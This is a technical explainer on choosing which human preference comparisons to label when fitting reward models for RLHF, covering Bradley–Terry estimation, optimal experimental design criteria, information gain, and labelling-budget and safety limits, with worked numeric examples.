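# Choosing which preference data to collect while learning a reward, under cost and safety limits

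## Learning a reward from comparisons that the learner selects

Preference learning methods infer what people want from their choices between options. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same request, or two movements of a robot, and marks the better one. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward, which gives every possible response a number that is higher for responses people like better. A second program then learns to produce responses with a high reward. Developers train language models such as ChatGPT this way and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. People's judgements take time and money, so it matters which pairs they see. In active preference learning, the system that fits the reward (the learner) also picks the pairs.

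Choosing comparisons well is hard because the value of a new judgement depends on the reward, which the learner does not yet know. The budget for judgements is also limited, and some responses can cause harm, either during learning or once the system is finished.

### The loop

In a comparison, the learner asks an annotator which of two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x is better. The annotator's answer is called a label. The learner chooses the prompt, the two responses and the annotator. After receiving the label, it re-estimates the reward from all the labels so far and uses the new estimate to make its next choice. When the budget runs out, the estimated reward is used to train or choose a policy, which is the rule, often a language model, that produces responses.

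Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, describe the same loop for questionnaires, made up of the respondents, an estimator and a question designer. Their estimator passes on a probability distribution over the unknown preferences rather than a single best guess. The question designer needs the distribution to choose between questions, because a best guess alone doesn't show where it is uncertain.

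The learner usually has many possible comparisons to choose from. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, put the usual number of prompts between 1,000 and 100,000, with up to a few dozen responses to each. With 1,000 prompts and twelve responses to each, there are 66,000 possible comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Common practice is to label two responses drawn at random, which ignores any information the learner could have about which pairs are worth labelling.

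A learner can choose several comparisons at once instead of updating after every label. Scheid and colleagues choose the entire set before labelling begins, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is impractical with a large labelling team. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, work with robots and a single person, who has to wait while the computer searches for the next question. To shorten the waits, they generate ten questions at a time, although they then need more questions in total.

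### From labels to reward weights

The simplest useful reward is linear. A feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into a list of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y)

The reward weights θ are the unknowns. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers in the network's last internal layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

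Scoring responses from their features, with shared weights, lets a label on one pair inform the predictions for all the others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this idea to a 1973 paper by Springall. Chatbot leaderboards can do without features and give each model its own score, because each model appears in many comparisons. The 2024 paper cites a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward learning, by contrast, a typical response appears in exactly one comparison, and the responses that matter most, the ones a future policy will produce, appear in none.

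Labels enter through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) for the feature difference, the features of the first response minus those of the second. The model assumes that the first response wins with probability

p = σ(zᵀθ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal rewards give p = ½, and a large gap in reward pushes p towards 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the formula above. Each response has a definite true reward. Each annotator perceives that reward with a personal bias and then picks whichever response looks better to them, without any further randomness. If the difference between the two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the formula above. A Gaussian difference gives a slightly different S-shaped curve, known as Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic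 version to its better empirical fit and easier mathematics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, which seems reasonable.

Suppose, for example, that responses have two features, accuracy and brevity, with true weights θ = (2, 0.5), and that only two comparisons are available. In the accuracy comparison, the responses differ only by one unit of accuracy, so z₁ = (1, 0). In the brevity comparison, they differ only by one unit of brevity, so z₂ = (0, 1). Annotators pick the more accurate response with probability σ(2) = 0.881 and the shorter one with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622.

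The learner sees only labels. Write ℓᵢ = 1 if the first response won comparison i and ℓᵢ = 0 if it lost. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, that is, the θ̂ that maximises

L(θ) = Σᵢ [ℓᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − ℓᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. Setting the slope of L to zero gives Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ = 0, so the wins predicted by the fitted weights must balance the observed wins along every feature. In the small instance, one can solve this by hand. If the more accurate response wins 44 times out of 50, the first weight is log(44/6) = 1.99. If the shorter response wins 31 times out of 50, the second weight is log(31/19) = 0.49.

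With one more win in each set, the first estimate rises to 2.20 (45 wins instead of 44), while the second rises only to 0.58 (32 instead of 31). The lopsided comparison gives the less stable estimate, and with few labels it can give no finite estimate. The more accurate response has a 28 per cent chance of winning all of the first ten labels, in which case the likelihood keeps growing as the first weight goes to infinity. Scheid and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a penalty on long weight vectors. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) caps the length of the vector instead.

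### The information matrix and the uncertainty ellipsoid

The information matrix measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around its maximum, and so how firmly the labels pin the weights down:

M(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

Each labelled comparison adds one term. The matrix zzᵀ represents the direction in which the comparison is informative and how far apart the two responses lie. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label, which peaks at 0.25 when either response is equally likely to be preferred and falls towards zero as the label becomes predictable. In the small instance, the factors are 0.105 for accuracy and 0.235 for brevity, so a label on the brevity comparison adds more than twice as much information about the brevity weight as a label on the accuracy comparison adds about the accuracy weight.

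The labels ℓᵢ do not appear in M, so the learner can calculate a comparison's contribution and decide whether to select it before paying anyone to answer it. However, M depends on the true weights through p, so the best choice of comparisons depends on the weights the learner is trying to find.

With many labels, the error θ̂ − θ behaves approximately like a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance M⁻¹. The weights that remain plausible then fill an ellipsoid around the estimate:

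{θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂) ≤ c}

The constant c sets the confidence level and equals 5.99 for two weights at 95 per cent. Suppose the learner buys 100 labels and splits them evenly. Then M has 5.25 and 11.75 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the standard errors are 0.44 for the accuracy weight and 0.29 for the brevity weight. The ellipse extends 1.07 to either side of the estimate along the accuracy axis and 0.71 along the brevity axis. Since the true brevity weight is only 0.5, 100 labels will often be too few to determine whether annotators like brevity at all.

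The same matrix gives the error for unlabelled pairs. The estimated reward gap for a feature difference z has variance zᵀM⁻¹z. For a pair in which one response is one unit more accurate and the other is one unit briefer, z = (1, −1). The true gap is 1.5, and the standard error after the hundred labels is 0.52.

The Gaussian picture is an approximation for large samples, but there are also proven bounds that hold at any sample size. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after n labels is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). They measure that error with the average of zzᵀ over the data, replacing the factors p(1 − p) with a single worst-case value. This makes the measure independent of the unknown weights but loosens the bound. Scheid and colleagues prove a similar bound with explicit constants, and it is very loose at realistic sizes. With 768 features,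 100,000 labels and a penalty of strength one, their formula allows an error of about 60 in the least-known direction, even though they assume that no two candidate weight vectors are more than 2 apart. These bounds show how error shrinks with more data and grows with more features, but M⁻¹ is the better guide to the actual size of the error at language-model scale.

### What comparisons leave open

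Adding the same constant to the reward of every response changes no win probability, because the constant cancels in the difference between two rewards. When both responses answer the same prompt, any term that depends only on the prompt also cancels. For example, all answers to medical questions could score three points higher without changing the probability of any label.

The information matrix is zero along some directions of θ, so the comparisons give no information about them. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the first weight stays unknown no matter how many labels are collected. They make the answer unique by requiring the weights to sum to zero. This convention selects one of the rewards that fit the labels equally well, but it adds no information about what people want.

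Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that ambiguity in a learned reward does no harm if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the application. Picking the best response to a prompt meets this condition, because adding the same constant to every candidate's reward doesn't change their ranking. But whether a response is acceptable at all depends on that constant, which comparisons don't determine, so a safety limit needs absolute labels. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a fitted reward by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against treating its raw score as a measurement.

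Scale is a different matter. Multiply all the weights by a positive number and every ranking stays as it was. For ranking, then, the learner needs only the reward direction, meaning the weights up to a positive factor. Bıyık and Sadigh accordingly score their estimates by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true weights, a measure on which (4, 1) is a perfect estimate of (2, 0.5). The labels, though, would look quite different:

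| Reward weights | Win probabilities (accuracy, brevity) | Factors p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 0.731, 0.562 | 0.197, 0.246 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.881, 0.622 | 0.105, 0.235 |
| (4, 1) | 0.982, 0.731 | 0.018, 0.197 |

Noisy labels, unlike error-free ones, carry information about the reward's scale, but they only measure the strength of a preference relative to the noise in people's answers. Sun and colleagues point out that one can absorb the size of the noise into the rewards, and with a single pool of annotators, no number of comparisons will distinguish strong preferences labelled carelessly from weak preferences labelled carefully. Bıyık and Sadigh restrict the weights to length at most one because rescaled weights give the same preferences, which is true when answers are error-free. Under their noise model, the restriction also limits how decisive a person can be, since the win probability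 for a feature difference of length one can't exceed 0.731.

The scale of the reward also matters when a language model trains on it. The usual training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues' formula for the best policy under this objective implies that doubling all the reward weights has the same effect as halving the penalty. A developer who knows only the direction of the reward weights still has to tune the penalty.

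### A labelling budget and two safety limits

Discussions of "constrained" preference learning run together restrictions that act on different things.

A labelling budget limits the number of labels. Each label uses money or an annotator's time, and the total must stay within the budget, though exceeding it harms only the person who pays.

A safety limit on the final policy requires a harm score, separate from the reward and called the cost in many papers, to stay at or below a threshold τ. In the linear case, the harm score is νᵀφ(x, y), and the learner may also have to estimate the harm weights ν. The options that meet the limit form the feasible set. Some versions apply the limit to the policy's average harm score, which allows an occasional bad response, while stricter versions apply it to every response. Both allow the learner to collect data on harmful responses as long as the final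 policy meets the limit.

A safety limit during collection applies to each response the learner tries. Any harm from a response happens before its label arrives, and the learner has to stay within τ before it has a good estimate of ν.

The safety limits that apply depend on where the responses are shown or carried out. Scheid and colleagues justify ignoring quality during collection by remarking that no one is harmed when labellers rate two bad completions. That is reasonable when paid annotators read clumsy or mistaken text, but less so when they have to read disturbing text. A simulated car can also crash any number of times without hurting anyone. But the argument does not hold for a chatbot that gathers comparisons from live users, or for a robot arm that performs both movements next to a person.

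In the small instance, suppose that the less accurate response in the accuracy comparison recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. With a budget of 100 labels, the learner can divide them between the two comparisons in any way. A limit on the final policy still allows any division, and only stops the policy from giving that response. If the limit covers collection and the responses go to live users, the learner cannot use the accuracy comparison, so all 100 labels go to brevity. The standard error of the brevity weight falls to 0.21, but the labels give no information about the accuracy weight, and the ellipse becomes an infinite strip. A safety limit on collection can therefore make part of the reward impossible to estimate, however large the budget.

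The word "feasible" can mislead readers of the robotics papers. Bıyık and Sadigh attach a "feasibility constraint" to their questions, which requires movements to obey the robot's dynamics but does not limit how dangerous they can be.

### Origins

The statistical half of the subject comes from the design of experiments. In *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), Kiefer and Wolfowitz asked at which values of the independent variable an experimenter should take observations, and in what proportions. An active learner faces the same question, with comparisons in place of values. A year later, in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, they proved that two natural criteria for a good design, one based on error in the weights and the other on error in predictions, lead to the same designs. Scheid and colleagues build their method for language models on that theorem.

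Control engineering supplied the other half. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum described dual control, the problem of steering a system whose properties are initially unknown. The controller has to act well on present knowledge and also experiment to act better later, and these aims can conflict. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision to the first, solves the problem in principle, but the calculation is often too large in practice, so engineers use approximations.

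In robotics, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues observed in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that people struggle to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, steer an arm with many joints or score a movement numerically, but can say which of two movements they prefer. Their system generated pairs of trajectories for people to compare, choosing each pair to rule out as many candidate reward weights as possible. In a driving simulation, it learned the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions, and the researchers then tested it with real people. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that this way of choosing pairs sometimes produces two movements that look equally good to the person, who then cannot answer confidently.

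Learning a reward for a language model can mean estimating thousands of weights, more than for a robot. The learner mostly chooses among responses the language model has already written, whereas in robotics it can design the trajectories to be compared. The many annotators differ in reliability, so Liu and colleagues treat choosing whom to ask as part of the same design problem as choosing what to ask.

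## Measuring how much a comparison would teach

The information matrix describes how much a set of labels reveals about all the reward weights. To decide which labels to collect, the learner has to reduce the matrix to a single number. Different ways of doing this favour different comparisons, because weights that are accurate overall can still rank some pairs wrongly.

Suppose for now that we know the weights and can calculate every win probability. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is the best one for a given set of weights. *D-optimal Factorial Designs under Generalized Linear Models* (2013) derives conditions for such designs in a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. A real learner doesn't know the true weights, so it has to make the same calculations with its current estimate.

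A design gives each candidate comparison i a share λᵢ of the labels, and the shares add up to one. The information per label is then

M(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

and n labels supply n times as much.

### Volume, average and worst case

The volume of the uncertainty ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√det M. A D-optimal design makes this volume as small as possible:

choose λ to maximise det M(λ)

In the small instance, with weights (2, 0.5), one comparison whose options differ only in accuracy and one whose options differ only in brevity, the determinant is 0.105λ₁ × 0.235λ₂. The label variances, 0.105 and 0.235, don't depend on how the labels are split, so the determinant is largest when λ₁λ₂ is largest, which happens when each comparison gets half of the labels. D-optimality divides the labels evenly whenever there are exactly as many independent comparisons as weights, no matter how predictable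 some of the answers are.

Another option is to minimise the average variance of the estimated weights, which statisticians call A-optimality:

choose λ to minimise trace M(λ)⁻¹

Here the sum to minimise is 1/(0.105λ₁) + 1/(0.235λ₂). It is smallest when each share is proportional to one over the square root of the label variance, which gives 60 per cent to accuracy and 40 per cent to brevity. The accuracy comparison gets the larger share because its answers are more predictable, so each one gives less information about the size of the weight.

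The average variance of the weights depends on the units of the features. If the developer measures brevity in units half as large, the same comparison has a feature difference of 2 and the brevity weight becomes 0.25. The best split then moves from 60/40 to 75/25, even though the responses and annotators are the same. This dependence on units matters for language models, whose internal features have no natural units. D-optimality avoids it and still gives 50/50. Averaging the variance of predicted reward gaps, instead of the variance of the weights, also avoids it.

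A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over the candidates:

choose λ to minimise the largest value of zᵀM(λ)⁻¹z

It suits a developer who wants to avoid a bad estimate of any candidate's reward gap. In the small instance, it splits 100 labels 69/31, which brings both standard errors to 0.37.

This result is consistent with Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem that the designs based on weights and on predictions are the same, because their theorem concerns ordinary regression, in which every observation is equally noisy. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, define G-optimality without the label variances, and that version does agree with D-optimality on 50/50. With the label variances included, the D-optimal design minimises the largest value of p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, which at the optimum equals d, the number of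 weights. If a candidate's value exceeds d, the design is not yet D-optimal and that candidate should get more labels. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) uses the theorem this way to check and improve designs.

In *Locally optimal designs for generalized linear models*, Idais (2019) derives exact solutions for Kiefer's family of criteria, which includes D-optimality and the average variance. A parameter k sets how much weight the criterion puts on the least-known directions. In the small instance, each share is proportional to the label variance raised to the power −k/(k + 1). The split is 50/50 at k = 0 and 60/40 at k = 1, and it approaches 69/31 as k grows.

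### Finding a single best option

All these criteria use the size of the error and ignore the size of the reward gaps. If the learner only has to find the best response, a large error on a response that is clearly worse does no harm. Write v for the features of the best response minus those of a rival. The design for this aim is

choose λ to minimise the largest value of vᵀM(λ)⁻¹v / (vᵀθ)²

with the maximum taken over the rivals. Dividing by the squared gap means that a close rival needs a precise estimate and a distant one does not.

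For example, suppose that one prompt has an accurate response, a short response and a response that is neither, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and rewards 2, 0.5 and 0. The learner needs to show that the accurate response beats the other two, but it doesn't need to know which of those two is better. If it can still use only the accuracy and brevity comparisons, the hard part is to show that the accurate response beats the short one, where v = (1, −1) and the gap is 1.5. The variance for this v is the sum of the two weight variances, so the best split is again 60/40.

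Zhao and Jun's formula for this design, known as XY-optimal, takes the maximum over all pairs of options. As written, it also requires the learner to rank the losing options. To find a single winner, the learner only needs to consider the pairs that contain the winner.

### Expected information gain

The criteria so far start from one known set of weights. Expected information gain starts from a probability distribution over the weights that remain plausible, and measures how much a label would narrow it on average. In principle, that means working out the distribution after each possible answer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) avoids this by rewriting the gain in terms of the label, which has only two possible values:

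gain(z) = h(p̄) − average of h(p)

In this formula, p is the win probability σ(zᵀθ) under one plausible set of weights, p̄ is its average over all plausible sets, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, in bits. The first term measures the total uncertainty about the label. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, because people answer noisily. The difference is large when some plausible weights give a win probability near 1 and others give one near 0.

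Ranking comparisons by the first term alone, the label entropy, is a common mistake because it can score an uninformative pair as highly as an informative one. Suppose the learner already knows that a pair is tied. Every plausible set of weights gives p = ½, so the label entropy is one bit, the highest possible value. The second term, the noise in the annotator's answer, is also one bit, so the gain is zero. For another pair, half of the plausible weights give a win probability of 0.9 and the other half give 0.1. The average is again ½ and the label entropy is again one bit, but the noise is only 0.47 bits, so the label provides 0.53 bits of information.

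Sadigh and colleagues made a version of this mistake in robotics with a method called volume removal, which selects the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the person two identical movements achieves the highest possible score. For two movements, the score depends only on the average win probability p̄ and is highest at ½, which identical movements always reach. They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice because the search tends to get stuck at a local optimum before it reaches the useless global one.

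The method also produces nearly equal pairs. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows only that the preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because an error-free answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but a real person can't see the difference. Expected information gain accounts for this in its second term, without a separate term for difficulty. Users found the resulting questions easier in simulations and in a study with a Fetch robot, and the robot learned faster in simulation.

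The learner still selects these questions one at a time, without looking ahead. Bıyık and colleagues show that, for a finite set of questions and ignoring sampling error, it gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information from the best sequence if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions as that sequence contains. About three times as many questions are therefore enough to get 95 per cent of the information.

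Expected information gain and D-optimality are closer than their formulas suggest, and the link between the two approaches is the subject of *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022). When the plausible weights roughly follow a Gaussian with covariance M⁻¹, where M now counts all the labels so far, their entropy depends on log det M. One more label then brings a gain of about

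½ log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z)

in natural-log units, which is half the increase in log det M. Choosing the most informative comparison is then the same as taking a greedy step towards a D-optimal design. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) takes such steps with the current estimate in place of the true weights. In the small instance, the gain from one more label on a comparison that already has m labels is ½ log(1 + 1/m), whichever comparison it is. The learner therefore alternates between the two and ends up at 50/50.

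### How different should the two responses be?

Which pairs a learner should ask about depends on whether it can design the pairs or has to take them as they are. Advice on this often sounds contradictory, with some recommending nearly tied pairs because their order is the most doubtful, and some recommending clearly different pairs because the answers will be less noisy.

A learner that can design its own comparisons can make the feature difference z longer. This raises the factor zzᵀ, but it also widens the reward gap and makes the label more predictable. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies such designs to the last layer of a neural reward model, describes this as a balance between exploring the feature space and avoiding trivial comparisons.

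Along a single direction, the best compromise follows from a short calculation. Write s = zᵀθ for the reward gap, which under the Bradley–Terry model is also the log-odds of a win. If the learner makes z longer without changing its direction, s grows in proportion, so the information about the weight along that direction is proportional to

s²σ′(s), where σ′(s) = p(1 − p)

Setting the slope to zero gives s tanh(s/2) = 2, whose positive solution is s = 2.40. The most informative comparison is therefore one that the better response wins about 92 per cent of the time.

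| Log-odds s | Win probability | Label variance σ′(s) | Information s²σ′(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 |

Any win probability between 82 and 97 per cent gives at least three quarters of the information available at the peak, so the learner doesn't have to hit the peak exactly. A near-tie with a win probability of 52.5 per cent gives less than one per cent of that information, even though its label has the highest variance in the table.

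In the small instance, the accuracy comparison, with s = 2, is close to the best length, but the brevity comparison, with s = 0.5, is far below it. If the learner could find two responses that differ by 4.8 units of brevity instead of one, each label would carry 7.5 times as much information about the brevity weight. With 100 labels, the standard error would fall from 0.21 to 0.08.

Textbooks on logistic regression give a different number. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* places half of the observations at log-odds of 1.54 and half at −1.54 (probabilities of 82 and 18 per cent) to estimate an intercept as well as a slope. A comparison normally has no intercept, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of z. But if annotators tend to favour whichever response they see first, the learner also has to estimate that bias, and 1.54 becomes the right target for estimating the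 slope and the bias together.

### When the candidates are fixed

Now suppose that the pool of pairs is fixed and the learner's aim is to predict the preferred response in every pair, so only the sign of each zᵀθ matters. The sign is right as long as the estimation error is smaller than the gap. For a safety margin of c standard errors, this requires

n > c² zᵀM(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²

The pair with the largest ratio determines how many labels the learner needs, which leads to the design that Zhao and Jun propose:

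choose λ to minimise the largest value of zᵀM(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²

This is the G-optimal criterion divided by the squared reward gap, which the paper writes as uncertainty divided by |zᵀθ|. In the small instance, each comparison's share of the labels is proportional to 1/(s²σ′(s)). This is 1/0.420 = 2.4 for accuracy and 1/0.059 = 17 for brevity, so accuracy gets 12 per cent and brevity gets 88 per cent.

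| Aim | Quantity to minimise | Labels, accuracy/brevity | Standard errors after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small uncertainty region | det M⁻¹ | 50/50 | 0.44, 0.29 |
| Small average variance | trace M⁻¹ | 60/40 | 0.40, 0.33 |
| No badly estimated gap | largest zᵀM⁻¹z | 69/31 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| Every sign correct | largest zᵀM⁻¹z/(zᵀθ)² | 12/88 | 0.89, 0.22 |

The last design has more than twice the others' error in the accuracy weight, but that weight is 2, so an error of 0.89 will rarely change its sign. Here the estimated sign of each weight is the majority vote on the corresponding comparison. Moving from 50 to 88 brevity labels cuts the chance of getting the sign of the brevity weight wrong from about 4 per cent to about 1 per cent. With 12 accuracy labels, the chance of getting the sign of the accuracy weight wrong is still below one in a thousand.

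Both pieces of advice therefore follow from the function s²σ′(s). A learner that can design its pairs should make s²σ′(s) as large as possible by choosing differences that are clear but not overwhelming. If the pairs are fixed and the learner needs the sign of every one, it should give the most labels to the pairs with the smallest s²σ′(s), which are usually the near-ties. Determining the sign with a margin of two standard errors takes about 10 labels for the accuracy comparison and about 68 for the brevity comparison. If the learner could replace the brevity pair with one 4.8 units long, it would need only about 9 labels to determine the same sign.

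Zhao and Jun explain their approach by calling near-ties the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the informative ones to label, which is slightly misleading. A single label on a near-tie gives less information about that pair's sign than a label on a clear difference gives about its own, which is why near-ties get more labels. Their criterion also doesn't always favour labelling the near-tie itself. If the pool contains a longer pair in the same direction, labelling that pair settles both signs sooner.

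### Zhao and Jun's algorithms and guarantees

The criterion depends on the true weights, so Zhao and Jun's first algorithm estimates them in rounds. After a warm-up with a G-optimal design, it computes a new design from the current estimate in each round, collects labels, and drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold that halves each round. When no pairs remain, it collects fresh labels on all the comparisons it chose after the warm-up and fits the final weights to those labels alone, because the confidence bound holds only if the labels used in the fit did not influence which comparisons were chosen.

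The main guarantee concerns label complexity, the number of labels that an algorithm needs before it can get every sign right with probability 1 − δ. The central quantity is the best achievable value of the criterion:

ρ* = minimum over λ of the largest zᵀM(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²

In the small instance ρ* is 19.4. Up to constants and an adjustment for rounding the shares, the upper bound on the number of labels is

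ℓL(ρ* + ρ₀) + Ldγ/κ + ℓr

The number of rounds, ℓ, grows with the logarithm of one over the smallest reward gap, and L is another logarithmic factor. The term ρ₀ is a multiple of the smallest achievable worst-case prediction variance, and κ is the smallest label variance among the candidates. The factor γ is proportional to the number of weights d, and r, of order d², accounts for rounding shares to whole numbers of labels. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning bound the error by a multiple of d/√n, regardless of the candidates. This bound is smaller when the candidates are easy to tell apart.

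Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm with the same guarantee. On average, it must buy at least

log(1/(2.4δ)) × minimum over λ of the largest 1/Σᵢ λᵢDᵢ(θ′)

labels, where the maximum runs over all weights θ′ that get some sign wrong. The quantity Dᵢ(θ′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities of comparison i under the true weights and under θ′, a measure of how quickly labels reveal that θ′ is false. (The 2.4 is a constant from the proof and has nothing to do with the most informative log-odds.) For the small instance with δ = 0.05, the bound comes to 76 labels, split 8/92. That is close to the 78 labels that the simpler calculation with two standard errors gives.

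The upper bound is much further away. In the same instance, the formula gives about 168,000 labels for the warm-up alone, mainly because γ contains a factor of 64. The formula also needs a lower limit on κ, which the learner would not normally know. The paper calls the label complexity nearly optimal and shows that the lower bound is at least a multiple of ρ*, with a factor that shrinks as the most predictable comparison becomes more predictable. But the warm-up and ρ₀ have no counterpart in the lower bound. The result identifies ρ* as what makes a set of candidates hard, but it does not help in deciding how many labels to buy.

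The second algorithm is simpler, and it is the one they tested on human preferences. For each pair, it calculates a confidence interval for the reward gap, with half-width D(z), and then labels the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|

This is how much further the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. In the small instance, suppose each comparison has 50 labels, the intervals are ordinary 95 per cent intervals, and the estimates are close to the truth. The accuracy interval has a half-width of 0.86 around a gap of 2, so it excludes zero and the sign of the gap is settled. The brevity interval has a half-width of 0.57 around a gap of 0.5, so it still includes zero and the next label goes to brevity. A method that always labels the comparison with the widest interval would choose accuracy instead.

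The difference grows with the number of weights. Zhao and Jun consider d comparisons, each of which depends on a different weight. All the weights equal 1 except the last, which is a small ε. Labelling the comparison with the widest interval spreads the labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops labelling the easy comparisons once they are settled and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

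### The experiments

Zhao and Jun compared the greedy rule with five other ways of choosing pairs:

- random sampling
- uncertainty sampling, which picks the smallest estimated gap
- selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in shuffled order and takes the first whose lower confidence limit is below a threshold such as 0.1
- a method called APO, which picks the widest interval
- a greedy D-optimal design

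The experiments used three public datasets of preferences between chatbot responses: Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Nectar, and a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. A frozen language model, Gemma 2, supplied the features, so only the linear reward weights had to be learned. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averages over 50 random training-test splits.

The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives on the Anthropic and UltraFeedback data. On Nectar it led at first, but uncertainty sampling caught up. On the Anthropic data, the D-optimal design started well and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and ended close to the greedy rule. This fits the formula, in which D(z) resembles the quantity behind D-optimal design and |zᵀθ̂| is the quantity uncertainty sampling uses. The paper attributes the stall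 to the D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects. However, it defines that design with label variances taken from the current estimate, which depends on the labels. A more likely reason is that the D-optimal design keeps refining its estimates of gaps whose sign is already clear.

These datasets hold one fixed label for each pair, so asking again would return the same answer. The theory assumes that each query returns a new noisy answer, as in the 12/88 calculation. On these real datasets, the learner can only resolve a near-tie by labelling other pairs that depend on the same weights, so the results test the greedy rule rather than the guarantee.

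In a separate experiment, Zhao and Jun tested their round-based algorithm on artificial data with 15 weights and 100 pairs. Sixty pairs were easy, with feature differences of length 1 and reward gaps between 0.61 and 1.00. The other forty were hard, with feature differences of length 0.15 and gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09. The hard pairs' feature differences all lay along one shared direction, apart from their component along the true weights. The algorithm warmed up on only 75 labels, far fewer than the theory requires, and reused all its earlier labels. Zhao and Jun counted a pair as certified when its estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty. By this measure, their algorithm beat all five alternatives at 10,048 and at 20,000 labels.

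Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest. It used its labels on the hard pairs, which share a direction, and left the intervals of many easy pairs wide. Labels on the hard pairs also taught it less, because a label on a pair of length 0.15 carries only about a fortieth of the information of a label on a unit-length pair with the same win probability. The experiment is therefore evidence against the literal rule of labelling whichever pair looks closest to a tie. It is weaker evidence that the round-based algorithm gets more signs right, because certification measures the learner's confidence, which the algorithm is designed to increase. The experiment also used an average of at least 100 labels per pair.

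### Does every sign matter?

Putting two nearly equal responses in the wrong order does little harm, but avoiding the mistake can take many labels. If their rewards differ by 0.01, establishing which is better with a margin of two standard errors takes about 160,000 labels on that pair, while choosing at random loses only 0.005 in reward on average. A large pool is bound to contain some pairs like this, and the pair with the smallest gap can then account for most of the labels needed.

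Earlier work mostly measured the loss of reward instead, meaning the reward of the best response minus that of the response the policy picks, at the worst prompt. Zhao and Jun reject this measure, first because existing results for it give only worst-case guarantees. That is a limitation of the proofs so far, not of the measure, since the design for a single best option already adapts to the gaps. Their second reason is that a reward can rank the best response first and still misorder the others. This is a fair objection if the reward will later train a policy, because training uses the scores of all responses. Even then, under Liu and colleagues' formula for the best policy, a small error in a reward gap changes the relative odds of two responses only slightly.

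In the small instance, the two aims don't conflict much. With 100 labels, the even split has an expected loss of about 0.02 over the two comparisons, and the 12/88 split brings it below 0.01. The conflict appears when the brevity weight is 0.05 instead of 0.5. The design for signs then gives accuracy only one label in about 670, so with a budget of 100, accuracy would normally get none. The learner would have to guess which response is more accurate and would lose 1 on average. With an even split, the expected loss is about 0.02, nearly all of it from brevity. Moving almost all the labels to brevity would reduce the brevity loss by only about 0.001.

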